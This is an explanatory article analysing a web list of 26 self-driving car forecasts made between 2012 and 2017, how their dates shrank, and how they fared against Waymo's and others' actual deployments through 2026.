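# The driverless-future.com list of self-driving car forecasts

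## What the page is and how to read an entry

Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts* is a web page that collects 26 public predictions about when self-driving cars would arrive. Most of the speakers worked for carmakers or their suppliers. The others include executives at technology companies, the head of an insurance institute, an association of engineers and a US Secretary of Transportation. The predictions date from September 2012 to October 2017. All but three were for a year that has now passed, which is why the list has been useful to people who think technology forecasts are too optimistic, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

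Each entry has a headline, a paraphrase of one to four sentences and a dated source. The BMW entry, for instance, has a headline about the launch of an autonomous car, the iNext, in 2021. The one-sentence paraphrase attributes the plan to the chief executive, Harald Krueger, at the annual shareholder meeting, and the source is the news site Electrek, dated May 12, 2016. A reader can get two figures from this entry, the target year (2021) and the horizon, which is the target year minus the year of the forecast (five years). New entries generally went on top, but one from April 2016 is above two from May.

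Twenty of the sources are news outlets or blogs, so most entries paraphrase somebody else's report. Five are interviews or press releases that give the speaker's own words. The remaining entry, a forecast by Google co-founder Sergey Brin, cites "Driverless car market watch", the site's name for itself.

### Who kept the list, and until when

The list has no byline, but the site's author wrote in the first person and is very likely Alexander Hars. A photograph of an Oxford University prototype is credited "Hars, 2013" in the 2013 posts collected under Driverless Future's *French, Japanese prime ministers jump on the driverless bandwagon*. Coursalytics' *Alexander Hars*, a profile in a directory of business courses, lists "driverless cars" among his skills. It says he has been managing director of the firm Inventivio since 2003 and was previously a professor at the University of Southern California's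 business school. The identification rests on the surname and the shared subject.

Hars followed the market because he expected it to upend the car industry and wanted companies and cities to prepare. Driverless Future's *Google's electric self-driving two seaters* summarizes cost calculations he presented at a research forum in Duisburg, which showed that fleets of self-driving taxis could halve the cost per person-kilometer compared with owning a car. He also offered workshops, and by 2018 he was calling for a moratorium on new public transport projects because self-driving cars might make them obsolete before they were finished. His own timeline, Driverless Future's *Autonomous vehicle roadmap*, had autonomous vehicles in more than 50 cities by 2019 and making 90% of all trips by 2030, though he called it an extreme among many possible futures.

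An enthusiast chose the entries and published no rule for choosing them. He did include some slow forecasts, such as an insurance executive's estimate of 15 to 20 years, and he left out some fast ones that he had reported elsewhere on the site, such as Volvo's plan to put 100 self-driving cars on Gothenburg's roads by 2017.

The list was meant to answer when driverless cars would be "available on the market", but Hars argued in an article on misconceptions, first published in June 2015, that this was the wrong question. He expected the first fully autonomous cars to be used in local taxi and bus fleets, whose operators could map one city, avoid snow and keep every vehicle within reach of a repair crew. Cars for private buyers, who want to drive across a whole country, would come several years later, according to Driverless Future. Many of the executives on the list were talking about cars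 for private buyers and others about fleets, but the list puts both under one heading.

The newest entry in the copy stored in November 2024 dates from October 26, 2017. Hars kept updating the site for about another year. He last updated his chart of California test permits in Driverless Future's *Monitoring the self-driving car innovation process* (2018) on November 18, 2018, and Brooks also dates the site's last updates to late 2018.

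### Levels of automation, and looser words

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the car industry, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much the human still has to do. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. The names used below for the higher levels follow lecture slides by Bergmann (2026).

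| Level | Name | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Partial automation | Watches the road the whole time while the car steers and controls its speed | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | Conditional automation | May look away in set conditions, but must take over when the car signals | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for motorways |
| 4 | High automation | Nothing, within set places and conditions | Waymo's robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver on board |
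| 5 | Full automation | Nothing, anywhere a person could drive | No carmaker sells one; it would be a car to sleep in on any road, in any weather fit for driving |

The steps between levels are far from equal. Mario Herger, a writer who predicted around 2017 that the last holder of a driver's license was not far off, told Dickmann (2026) that the real technical leap is between Levels 3 and 4. Hars made a related argument in 2013. If a driver needs more than a few seconds to look up and make sense of the road before taking over, the car must handle whatever happens in that time on its own, including a cloudburst or a cyclist on the highway. He reasoned that a car that can do that can probably also drive a long way in heavy rain, and concluded that driver assistance would not grow into full autonomy by small steps. If he was right, a carmaker's success with assisted highway driving was poor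 evidence that its driverless car was on the way. Established carmakers were slow to reach even Level 3. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) names Honda and Mercedes as the first to announce Level 3 cars for sale, citing reports from 2021.

Only two of the 26 entries, both from 2016, give an SAE level, and in both it is Level 4. The others use the terms "self-driving", "autonomous" and "driverless", whose meanings varied from speaker to speaker. For Hars, a fully autonomous car was one that could drive with nobody in it. In the World Economic Forum's *Shifting Gears to Driverless* (2017), an autonomous car has a driver, who can choose not to drive for a while, and only a driverless car does without one. The headline of The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla will have self-driving cars in three years, Elon Musk says*, from September 2014, used "self-driving" for even less automation.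 In the article, Musk expected some parts of the technology in three years and the full version in five or six.

Even "Level 4" had two meanings. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had its own scale, whose top level, 4, meant a car that performs all the safety-critical driving for an entire trip. Electrek (2015) used that scale to explain what Musk meant by "complete autonomy". Hars equated "full autonomy" with Level 4 in his roadmap. But in the 2016 entry for Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, Hars explained SAE Level 4 as a car that needs no driver but may not be able to drive everywhere. A Level 4 forecast from 2015 may therefore describe a more capable car than one from 2016.

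### Four kinds of claim

In thirteen of the entries, a company promises something about its own product, such as BMW's iNext. These are the easiest to check because the named company either delivered what it promised or did not.

Eight of the forecasts are expectations about the industry as a whole. The one headlined "Volkswagen expects first self driving cars on the market by 2019" came from Johann Jungwirth, the company's head of digitalization strategy. The headline looks like a promise from Volkswagen, but Hars added that Jungwirth "did not claim that these would be Volkswagen models," so a rival's success would also have made him right. Mark Fields, Ford's chief executive, made one forecast about the industry and another about his own company. In February 2015 he thought somebody would have fully autonomous cars on the market within five years, but was reluctant to commit Ford. In August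 2016 he committed Ford to driverless cars for commercial fleets by 2021.

Four entries forecast how common the cars will be. In one of these, the oldest entry on the list, expert members of the IEEE, the engineers' association, estimated that up to 75% of all vehicles would be autonomous by 2040. That is much harder to achieve than a first sale, because old cars stay on the road for years and nearly every new car would have to be autonomous well before 2040. "Up to" also makes the figure a maximum, and people tend to drop that qualifier when they repeat a forecast. Lee and Pokutta (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, gave the IEEE's projection as "about 75%".

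The remaining entry, Toyota's, describes a limited capability. The headline gives 2020 for the "first autonomous Toyota", and the restriction to highways appears only in the text below. Such a car could have been Level 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether the driver had to keep watching. Anyone who sorts the list by headline will group it with cars that have no steering wheel.

Some forecasts could fit more than one of these groups. Travis Kalanick's forecast that Uber's fleet would be driverless by 2030 counts here as a promise about his own company, but he also expected the service to be so cheap and widespread that nobody would need to own a car.

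### From an interview to a headline

The entry for Musk of October 2014 shows how much a forecast can change before it reaches the list. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, spoke to Betty Liu of Bloomberg TV the day after presenting a new version of the Model S sedan. In a transcript from Hedge Fund Alpha, apparently of that interview, he said true autonomous driving would "probably" be possible in five or six years. A couple of years earlier, he had thought it would take ten. He expected that regulators would then probably need another two or three years to be sure the cars were much safer than human drivers.

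Counting from 2014, the two forecasts are that the technology would be ready in 2019 or 2020 and that regulators would approve it between 2021 and 2023.

News outlets picked different ends of that range. HuffPost opened its report with autonomous cars on the road by 2023, the latest year the figures allow. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*, about the same interview, had "5 To 6 Years" in its headline, with no time added for regulators. Hars cited HuffPost and used its year in his own headline, "Tesla CEO expects true autonomous driving by 2023". This combines Musk's phrase for the technology with the last year of his range for approval. The text below the headline is more faithful and gives both time spans, but its quotation from Musk omits a "maybe" that Business Insider kept and an "I think" that HuffPost kept.

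So the quotation made Musk sound more certain than he was, and the headline made his forecast sound further off. The headline gives a horizon of nine years, while his comments about the technology give five or six, and the choice between them affects any count of hits and misses.

In the next Musk entry, from September 2015, Musk expected a fully autonomous Tesla to be ready by 2018 and approved one to three years later. Both dates were two years earlier than in his forecast of eleven months before, with readiness moving from 2020 to 2018 and approval from 2023 to 2021. Hars correctly describes this in the text of the entry as an acceleration by two years. But the earlier headline gave only 2023, while the new one gives both 2018 and 2021, so someone who compares the first date in each will conclude that Musk brought his forecast forward by five years.

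### What an entry leaves out

No entry includes a probability. The 75% in the IEEE's forecast is a share of vehicles, not a measure of the engineers' confidence. Readers have to judge confidence from the verbs, which vary. Companies "plan", executives "expect", and Dieter Zetsche, the chairman of Daimler, thought in January 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles "could" be available by 2025. A claim that something could happen is hard to prove wrong. Readers would need a number, such as 30% or 90%, to tell a hopeful guess from a firm commitment, and some of these speakers might have chosen a low one.

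Hars also did not define what would count as success. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, expected "a large number" of self-driving cars on the road by 2019, but it is unclear whether a few hundred would be enough. Hars was more specific in the entry for Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA than in most others. He specified that the forecast meant cars driving on the road with the main legal questions settled, and that technical readiness alone would not count. He still did not say how many cars, where, or whether a person could be sitting behind the wheel.

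The list also doesn't score its forecasts. Hars knew that some plans were slipping when he wrote his outlook for 2018, which is on the same page as Driverless Future's *The auto industry is channeling billions into autonomous vehicle technology*. He noted there that Tesla had delayed its target for full self-driving by two years and that Volvo had in effect canceled the Gothenburg trial. He also wrote that BMW seemed to have reduced its aims for 2021, but removed that sentence on January 16, 2018. The list includes none of these changes and still gives 2021 as the date for BMW's iNext.

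## What was forecast from 2012 to 2017

From 2012 to 2014, the typical forecast on the Driverless Future list put self-driving cars ten years away. In 2016 and 2017, every forecast put them within five years. The table lists all 26 forecasts by date, with horizons in years.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Target year | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2012 | Expert members of the IEEE | Up to 75% of all vehicles autonomous | 2040 | 28 |
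| Oct 2012 | Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | Google's driverless cars on the market | 2018 | 6 |
| Oct 2012 | Justin Rattner, chief technology officer of Intel | Driverless cars available | 2022 | 10 |
| Dec 2012 | Continental, a car-parts supplier | Fully autonomous driving available | 2025 | 13 |
| Jan 2013 | Carlos Ghosn, chief executive of Nissan | Driverless cars in showrooms | 2020 | 7 |
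| Feb 2013 | Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute | Truly autonomous cars populate US roads | 2028–2032 | 17 |
| Aug 2013 | Andy Palmer, executive vice president of Nissan | Fully autonomous Nissans on sale, able to drive in city traffic | 2020 | 7 |
| Jan 2014 | Dieter Zetsche, chairman of Daimler | Fully autonomous vehicles could be on the market | 2025 | 11 |
| Oct 2014 | Wolfgang Epple, research director of Jaguar Land Rover | Fully autonomous Jaguars and Land Rovers | 2024 | 10 |
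| Oct 2014 | Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla | True autonomous driving, with regulators' approval | 2023 | 9 |
| Oct 2014 | Stefan Moser, head of product and technology communications at Audi | Next A8 sedan drives itself with full autonomy | 2017 | 3 |
| Feb 2015 | Mark Fields, chief executive of Ford | Fully autonomous cars on the market, from some company | 2020 | 5 |
| Aug 2015 | Travis Kalanick, chief executive of Uber | Uber's fleet driverless | 2030 | 15 |
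| Sep 2015 | Anthony Foxx, US Secretary of Transportation | Driverless cars in use all over the world | 2025 | 10 |
| Sep 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Fully autonomous Tesla ready (approved by 2021) | 2018 | 3 |
| Oct 2015 | Toyota | First models capable of autonomous highway driving | 2020 | 5 |
| Jan 2016 | Andrew Ng, chief scientist of Baidu | Large number of self-driving cars on the road (mass production by 2021) | 2019 | 3 |
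| Feb 2016 | Raj Nair, head of product development at Ford | Level 4 vehicles on the market | 2020 | 4 |
| Apr 2016 | Johann Jungwirth, head of digitalization strategy at Volkswagen | First self-driving cars on the market, from some company | 2019 | 3 |
| May 2016 | Richard Holman, head of foresight and trends at GM | Self-driving cars on the road, or sooner | 2020 | 4 |
| May 2016 | Harald Krueger, chief executive of BMW | Self-driving electric car, the iNext | 2021 | 5 |
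| Aug 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | Cars without steering wheel or pedals for commercial fleets | 2021 | 5 |
| Aug 2016 | Delphi and Mobileye, suppliers | Level 4 system for use in a variety of cars | 2019 | 3 |
| Aug 2016 | nuTonomy, a start-up | Commercial self-driving taxis in Singapore (ten cities by 2020) | 2018 | 2 |
| Jan 2017 | Scott Keogh, head of Audi of America | An Audi that really drives itself | 2020 | 3 |
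| Oct 2017 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA | Fully autonomous cars on the road | 2021 | 4 |

### The first eleven, 2012 to 2014

The oldest forecast also has the latest target year. In a press release carried by The Auto Channel as *Look Ma, No Hands! Driverless Vehicles* (2012), the IEEE expected many autonomous cars by 2040 because they could use existing roads, whereas other kinds of intelligent transportation would need new infrastructure. The engineers thought the largest barrier would be getting drivers and passengers to accept the cars. In July 2014, Autocar Pro (2014) reported on an IEEE survey in which experts expected mass-produced cars to have no steering wheels or pedals by 2035. Hars did not add this forecast to the list.

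Reports differ on how soon Brin expected Google's cars. He spoke on September 25, 2012, when California's governor came to Google's headquarters to sign a law on testing driverless cars. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported that he predicted autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade, so by 2022. Mountain View Voice (2012) quoted him as saying you could "count on one hand" the years until people could experience the technology. He said Google employees would test the cars within a year, and the public would get them "several years after that". Hars dated this forecast to 2018, allowing a year for the employees and at most five more for the public. Brin also said that Google's cars had driven only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by a human, and that this was not good enough.

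The Continental entry on the list is described as "fully autonomous driving", without the most important condition, that the system would work only on freeways. Continental (2012) expected to have this "fully automated" system in 2025, for speeds of up to 130 km/h. The driver would have to take over at the exit, and if he didn't respond, the car would stop on the hard shoulder. Hars mentioned the freeway restriction in a January 2013 post on Driverless Future and found it hard to see how the 2025 system differed from the "highly automated" one that Continental planned for 2020.

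Nissan also soon qualified its two forecasts for 2020. Ghosn made his at the Detroit motor show, according to Poughkeepsie Nissan's *Driverless Cars Coming To Showrooms By 2020, Says Nissan CEO Carlos Ghosn* (2013), a car dealer's copy of the original article. Hars placed it at CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas. That August, Nissan (2013) promised "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles" by the same year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan's driverless car?* reported that Ghosn said in the summer of 2014 that the 2020 car would not be fully autonomous. By the New York motor show of 2016, he was distinguishing autonomous cars from driverless ones. Autocar reported that he expected a car to drive itself through a city by 2020 with a driver who could take back control at any time. In January 2018, he told Gharib (2018), in *This CEO Is Racing to Be at the Forefront*,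 that mass-market driverless vehicles were four to five years off, which means 2022 or 2023. The list includes none of these later statements and still gives 2020 for both Nissan entries.

### The next fifteen, 2015 to 2017

Two forecasts from the late summer of 2015 were still for ten or more years ahead, and both described cars in very wide use. Kalanick tweeted about Uber's whole fleet, and Foxx spoke at the Frankfurt motor show about driverless cars all over the world. None of the twelve entries after Foxx's has a target year later than 2021.

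Several of those twelve came from companies planning a specific product. Delphi and Mobileye planned to sell a ready-made driving system, which would have spared carmakers from developing their own. NuTonomy, which had just begun trials in one district of Singapore, aimed to start a commercial service there within two years and reach ten cities within four. Holman's forecast was closer to a report of industry opinion. He told a conference in Detroit that most participants now expected self-driving cars by 2020 or sooner.

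The list includes two forecasts of a self-driving Audi, each three years ahead. The first, from October 2014, was for an A8 in 2017, and the second, from January 2017, was for an unnamed model in 2020.

### How much the horizons shrank

In order of size, the horizons are:

- 2012 to 2014: 3, 6, 7, 7, 9, **10**, 10, 11, 13, 17, 28
- 2015 to 2017: 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, **4**, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15

The medians, in bold, are 10 years and 4 years. Seventeen of the 26 target years are 2021 or earlier, four from the first period and thirteen from the second.

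A few of these figures involve a choice. Hartwig estimated 15 to 20 years, which Hars converted to 2028 to 2032, though 20 years from February 2013 would be 2033. The table uses the middle of Hars's range, 2030, but any year in the range gives the same median. Ng, nuTonomy and Musk (in 2015) each gave an earlier and a later date, and the table uses the earlier. Using the later dates would raise the second median to 5. For Musk's 2014 forecast, the table uses 2023, the year in the headline. Using 2020, his latest date for the technology alone, would leave the first median at 10 and raise the number of forecasts with a target year of 2021 or earlier to 18.

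About half of the fall in the forecast horizon, from 10 years to 4, is due to time passing. In the first group, the median forecast dates from 2013 and the median target year is 2023. In the second group, those years are 2016 and 2020. If the later speakers had still named 2023, their horizon would have been seven years, three shorter than the first group's. The other three years of the fall came from people naming earlier dates.

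The mix of claims also changed. The two forecasts with the longest horizons in the first group, the IEEE's and Hartwig's, were about how common the cars would be rather than when they would first be sold. But the median horizon of companies' promises about their own products also fell, from 8 years to 3. One person picked these promises, six from the first period and seven from the second, so the drop describes the list but is only weak evidence about the industry.

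### Musk and Ford change their dates

Musk brought his date forward faster than the list shows, because the list omits his December 2015 forecast. In September and October 2014, he thought the technology for full autonomy was five or six years away. In September 2015, he told a Danish interviewer it was "approximately three years" away, according to Futurism's *Tesla cars could be fully autonomous in three years, says Elon Musk*. That December, his estimate was approximately two years, according to Korosec's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (2015).

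Musk told Korosec that full autonomy meant a car less likely than a human driver to have an accident. Korosec understood it to mean a car that could drive on any road in any conditions. In the same interview, Musk dismissed a self-driving car that the hacker George Hotz had developed in a garage, because a demonstration is easy and software that works on millions of different roads is hard. But he thought that Tesla already had "all the pieces" and that refining them would take thousands of people two years.

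Ford took longer to commit. At a dinner in Las Vegas in January 2015, Fields was already predicting that the industry would have driverless cars on the road in five years, but he excluded Ford, which wanted to put driver assistance into affordable cars (Transport Topics' *Ford CEO Predicts Driverless Cars on Roads in Five Years* has the fullest account). A year later he told MIT Technology Review (2016) that Ford had still not set a time frame.

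Seven months later, on August 16, 2016, Ford announced that it intended to have a "high-volume" Level 4 vehicle in commercial operation in 2021. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) includes the full press release. The date had slipped by a year, from 2020 to 2021, but the new target also required a factory and customers.

He soon sounded less comfortable with it. In February 2017 he worried that pressure to launch within five years could lead some company to release a car "before it's ready and then there's an event" (John, 2017, *This Is What Scares Ford's CEO About Self-Driving Cars*). By August his successor, Jim Hackett, was saying Ford was rethinking how people would want to use the technology.

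### Why the dates gathered around 2020

By the end of 2015, Google was testing a prototype with no steering wheel or brake pedal and, according to Korosec, hoped to bring its technology to market by 2020. Carmakers then named similar dates after far less testing. Wolf Street's *What Ford's New Guy Said about the Future of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) reports that Waymo (the new name of Google's project) had driven 635,867 test miles in California, compared with 638 for BMW and 590 for Ford. Ford was also testing in Arizona and Michigan, so its real total was higher, but probably still far below Waymo's.

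Better machine vision made the dates seem plausible. Explaining his five-year forecast in January 2015, Fields said that cameras, sensors, software and algorithms were "moving very, very fast", IBTimes UK reported. Much of that progress came from deep learning, in which software learns from large numbers of examples to recognize things such as pedestrians and stop signs. Ford's promise for 2021 came with the purchase of SAIPS, an Israeli computer-vision company, and a $75 million investment in Velodyne, which made laser sensors.

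In January 2016 GM invested $500 million in the ride-hailing company Lyft, and later that year it bought Cruise, a developer of self-driving cars. That September, Elliot Garbus, an Intel vice president, told a conference that carmakers had been advancing step by step while start-ups ran what looked like "science projects", until "something happened on New Year's" and a race began (Zoia, 2016, *Autonomous-Vehicle Race On, Intel Executive Says*). Garbus was not a neutral observer, since Intel was developing a self-driving platform with BMW and Mobileye. But Hars also dated the race to 2016, and his count of companies with Californian test permits rose slowly until the third quarter of that year and steeply in 2017.

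Ghosn and Palmer had named 2020 three years before GM's deals, so the deals can't be the source of that date. But they help explain why a cautious company like Ford set its own date in 2016. Ford had not yet decided whether to work with Uber, Lyft or nobody, and it wanted to look like a good partner. *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021* (Sage and Lienert, 2016) quotes its head of research, Ken Washington: "We're saying to partners, we are the winning partner." There was a lot of money to compete for. Hars noted on Driverless Future that many billions of dollars went into acquisitions in 2017, and that SoftBank's investment fund put $2.25 billion into Cruise the following year.

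Some dates also moved earlier because companies had chosen an easier type of car to develop. In December 2015, Leftlane News' *Musk* put the consensus of established carmakers at 2025 to 2030. Eight months later, Electrek considered Ford's date of 2021 in line with most of the industry. Ford's 2021 car, however, was for ride-hailing fleets, and Fields had told MIT Technology Review that he expected such cars to start in areas with detailed 3D maps. Nair still said 2025 or later for a version that ordinary buyers could own.

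### What others expected at the time

In July 2018, the accountancy firm BDO averaged the industry's forecasts and got early 2021. The average was June 11, 2021 for carmakers and March 14, 2020 for ride-hailing companies and technology suppliers, according to Robotics & Automation News' *New study by BDO shows when driverless cars will arrive*. BDO's overall average is close to that of the list's fifteen forecasts from 2015 to 2017, which is 2020.7. This agreement doesn't count for much, because BDO and Hars drew on much the same material. BDO took its dates from the companies and experts themselves, through interviews with executives and other news sources, according to Workplace Insight's *Driverless vehicles will be on our roads within three years* (2018).

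Engineers outside the companies were sometimes more doubtful. In Oxford Robotics Institute's *Self-Driving Cars* (2018), an engineer who worked on autonomous cars wrote in mid-2018 that he did not expect them to operate on a large scale between 2018 and 2020, the years many chief executives had promised. He added that the companies could argue they had never promised large-scale operation, but that they had "made it sound like it was coming towards everyone's driveway".

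## What happened when the dates came due, 2018 to 2026

By the end of 2025, 23 of the 26 forecasts had come due. None of them came true on a strict reading, which was also Rodney Brooks's verdict, but ten did on a lenient reading.

Under the strict reading, a forecast was met only if the named company delivered the named product to customers by the target year. Ten of the 23 forecasts were about the industry or the roads in general, so any company's car counts for those, as long as customers could buy it.

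Under the lenient reading, a forecast is met if by the target year anyone had run the kind of car it described, even as a small local service. Selling rides to the public counts the same as selling cars, and ambiguous wording is read in the speaker's favor. But if the speaker specified a car for private buyers, a large number of cars or a particular city, that part still has to be true. Tests closed to the public don't count.

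### Thirteen promises, none kept

Audi missed its 2017 date, although it built the hardware. The A8 it unveiled that July had a Level 3 system for traffic jams, meant to drive on divided highways at up to 60 km/h while the driver looked away. Audi never switched the system on for customers, and in April 2020 it told Automotive News Europe that it had given up on doing so in that generation of the car. It had no other self-driving model on sale by the end of 2020, so Keogh's forecast failed too.

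Ford put $1 billion into a start-up, Argo AI, in February 2017 to develop the driving system for its 2021 fleet cars. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," Jim Hackett said in April 2019. A year later Ford postponed the service to 2022, citing the pandemic. Argo's cars began carrying Lyft passengers in Miami in December 2021, with safety drivers. In October 2022 Ford announced that Argo would close and wrote off $2.7 billion.

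NuTonomy never opened its commercial service in Singapore, let alone in ten cities. Delphi bought the company in late 2017, then renamed itself Aptiv. Delphi's plan with Mobileye got as far as demonstration drives in Las Vegas, and neither company had a Level 4 system on sale in 2019.

BMW launched the iNext in 2021, as the iX. It was electric, as Krueger had said, but the driver had to watch the road the whole time. Nissan's best system in 2020 was ProPILOT 2.0, on sale in Japan since September 2019, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways but still required them to watch the road. Toyota missed its date by about three months. In April 2021 it began selling Advanced Drive, a similar system that was also Level 2.

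When Continental spun off its car-parts business in September 2025, it had not sold the self-driving system for freeways that it had promised for that year. Jaguar Land Rover had no self-driving car of its own in 2024. Google came closer to meeting its forecast. Waymo, the successor to its self-driving car project, started charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, within Brin's target year, but with an employee behind the wheel.

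Tesla missed both of Musk's dates, 2018 and 2023, and its customers still have to supervise their cars. The company now expects to lift that requirement in the second quarter of 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. Even then, owners would be adding their cars to a taxi fleet that Tesla manages, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates. Many owners may be left out. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, quotes a question in which a shareholder says Tesla has acknowledged that cars with its Hardware 3 computer can't support unsupervised driving. Tesla began fitting that computer in 2019, a year after Musk's first date.

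The other ten forecasts also fail, because nobody had sold a driverless car to the public by the end of 2025. This is harsh on Holman and Huang, who spoke only of cars on the road. Their forecasts would pass if the strict reading did not require a car that customers could buy.

Holman was reporting what the industry thought, so GM's own record doesn't affect his score. GM told investors in 2017 that it would launch a robotaxi service in 2019, and missed that date. Its subsidiary Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. That month California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. GM ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

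### What Waymo's service near Phoenix changes

On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs. It had tested cars there with nobody in the driver's seat since late 2017, and in 2019 it gave some of its invited test riders driverless trips. The October launch was the first time an ordinary customer could pay for one.

Holman's forecast that self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020 or sooner is the easiest to count as correct, because he set no minimum number of cars and didn't say that anyone would be able to buy one.

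Nair's forecast counts as correct only on a slightly more lenient reading. Waymo's cars were Level 4, which allows for a service confined to a few suburbs. "Hit the market" fits less well, because Nair ran product development for a company that sells cars, and his listeners probably pictured a car they could buy. But a taxi ride is also a product, so on this reading his forecast came true twelve weeks before the deadline.

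Huang's four-year forecast came due in October 2021, when the Phoenix service was a year old. His entry also required the key legal issues to be resolved. Arizona had resolved them by 2018, but California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides until 2023. The forecast was met if resolving them in one state is enough.

The table applies the lenient reading to all 23, in order of target year.

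| Target year | Speaker | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Moser, Audi | Missed | No self-driving sedan on sale |
| 2018 | Brin, Google | Missed | Paid rides had an employee at the wheel |
| 2018 | Musk, Tesla (2015 forecast) | Missed | No driverless car for private owners |
| 2018 | nuTonomy | Missed | No commercial service in Singapore |
| 2019 | Ng, Baidu | Missed | Mostly test cars, with safety drivers |
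| 2019 | Jungwirth, Volkswagen | Missed | Driverless rides by invitation only |
| 2019 | Delphi and Mobileye | Missed | No ready-made Level 4 system on sale |
| 2020 | Ghosn, Nissan | Missed | No driverless cars in showrooms |
| 2020 | Palmer, Nissan | Missed | No driverless cars for consumers |
| 2020 | Keogh, Audi | Missed | No driverless cars for consumers |
| 2020 | Fields, Ford (2015 forecast) | Met | Waymo, Phoenix |
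| 2020 | Toyota | Met | Hands-off highway driving from Nissan |
| 2020 | Nair, Ford | Met | Waymo, Phoenix |
| 2020 | Holman, GM | Met | Waymo, Phoenix |
| 2021 | Krueger, BMW | Missed | No driverless cars for consumers |
| 2021 | Fields, Ford (2016 forecast) | Missed | No taxi service without steering wheels |
| 2021 | Huang, NVIDIA | Met | Waymo, Phoenix |
| 2022 | Rattner, Intel | Met | Waymo, Phoenix |
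| 2023 | Musk, Tesla (2014 forecast) | Met | Waymo, Phoenix and San Francisco |
| 2024 | Epple, Jaguar Land Rover | Met | Waymo's fleet of Jaguars |
| 2025 | Continental | Met | Waymo on freeways |
| 2025 | Zetsche, Daimler | Met | Waymo, several cities |
| 2025 | Foxx, US government | Missed | Driverless services in too few countries |

Several of these forecasts could be judged the other way. Epple expected fully autonomous Jaguars within ten years, and by 2024 people in three American cities were riding in them because Waymo had chosen the electric Jaguar I-PACE for its fleet. But Waymo supplied the driving system, which is surely not what Epple had in mind. Continental gets credit because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, seven weeks before the deadline. Toyota gets credit only because its entry doesn't specify whether the driver may stop watching the road. It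 would lose that credit if "autonomous" were taken to mean at least Level 3.

Foxx's forecast is the hardest to judge. By the end of 2025 the public could ride in cars with nobody at the wheel in the United States, several Chinese cities and Abu Dhabi, but not in Europe, Africa or South America. His whole forecast was that such cars would be "all over the world", so the lenient reading used elsewhere, which ignores how widely the cars had spread, would leave nothing to test.

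Whether Brin's forecast counts as a miss depends on how Hars dated it. If Brin meant "within a decade", as Chea reported, the deadline was 2022, and Google's own company met it two years early. His would then be the only promise on the list that was met even under the strict reading.

Nine of the ten successes are Waymo's, and the three that depend on its 2020 Phoenix launch would have been misses if the service had opened in January 2021 instead. The long forecasts did much better than the short ones: five of the six made nine or more years ahead were met, compared with five of the other seventeen. None of the seven made three years ahead or less was met. But these results are not independent, because most of them depend on when Waymo launched, and most of the short forecasts were for dates before that.

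### Remote assistance

All nine of those successes also depend on counting a Waymo car as driverless even though people help it remotely. When the car meets a situation it can't resolve, such as cones that seem to close every lane, it can send its camera images and a question to a person in an operations center. The person might confirm which lane is open or suggest a path around the obstruction. The car's software still steers and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion.

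SAE calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time. A Level 4 car may receive advice as long as it can bring itself to a safe stop when none comes, so remote assistance doesn't count against Nair's forecast, which specified Level 4. But Fields, Huang, Zetsche and others said "fully autonomous", and they lose their credit if a car that sometimes needs human advice doesn't meet that description. If such a car isn't driverless at all, only Toyota's forecast still gets credit, and the lenient score drops from ten to one.

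Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the company's state filings that Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, but nearly half of the miles were driven with no rider aboard, and some of the stops must have happened then. If stops are equally common with and without passengers, a rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles and an average ride of 4.25 miles mean that a passenger would see a stop on roughly one ride in 50.

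The rate works out to about one stop every 200 miles. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The two figures may not be comparable, because help given to a moving car would not be recorded as a stop. Still, a Waymo car in 2026 does nearly all of its driving without advice, so it seems reasonable to call it driverless.

Hubbard also found that the number of stops per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters. The need for help grew with the miles driven, including miles without passengers, so a much larger fleet will need a larger staff unless the number of stops per mile falls.

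### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. It was the company's busiest month in the state, with 50% more rides than a year earlier. The summer had been weaker, and the quarter's total of 4.08 million rides was 3% lower than the previous quarter's. Hubbard links the dip to a pause in freeway driving that lasted more than two months and ended in late July.

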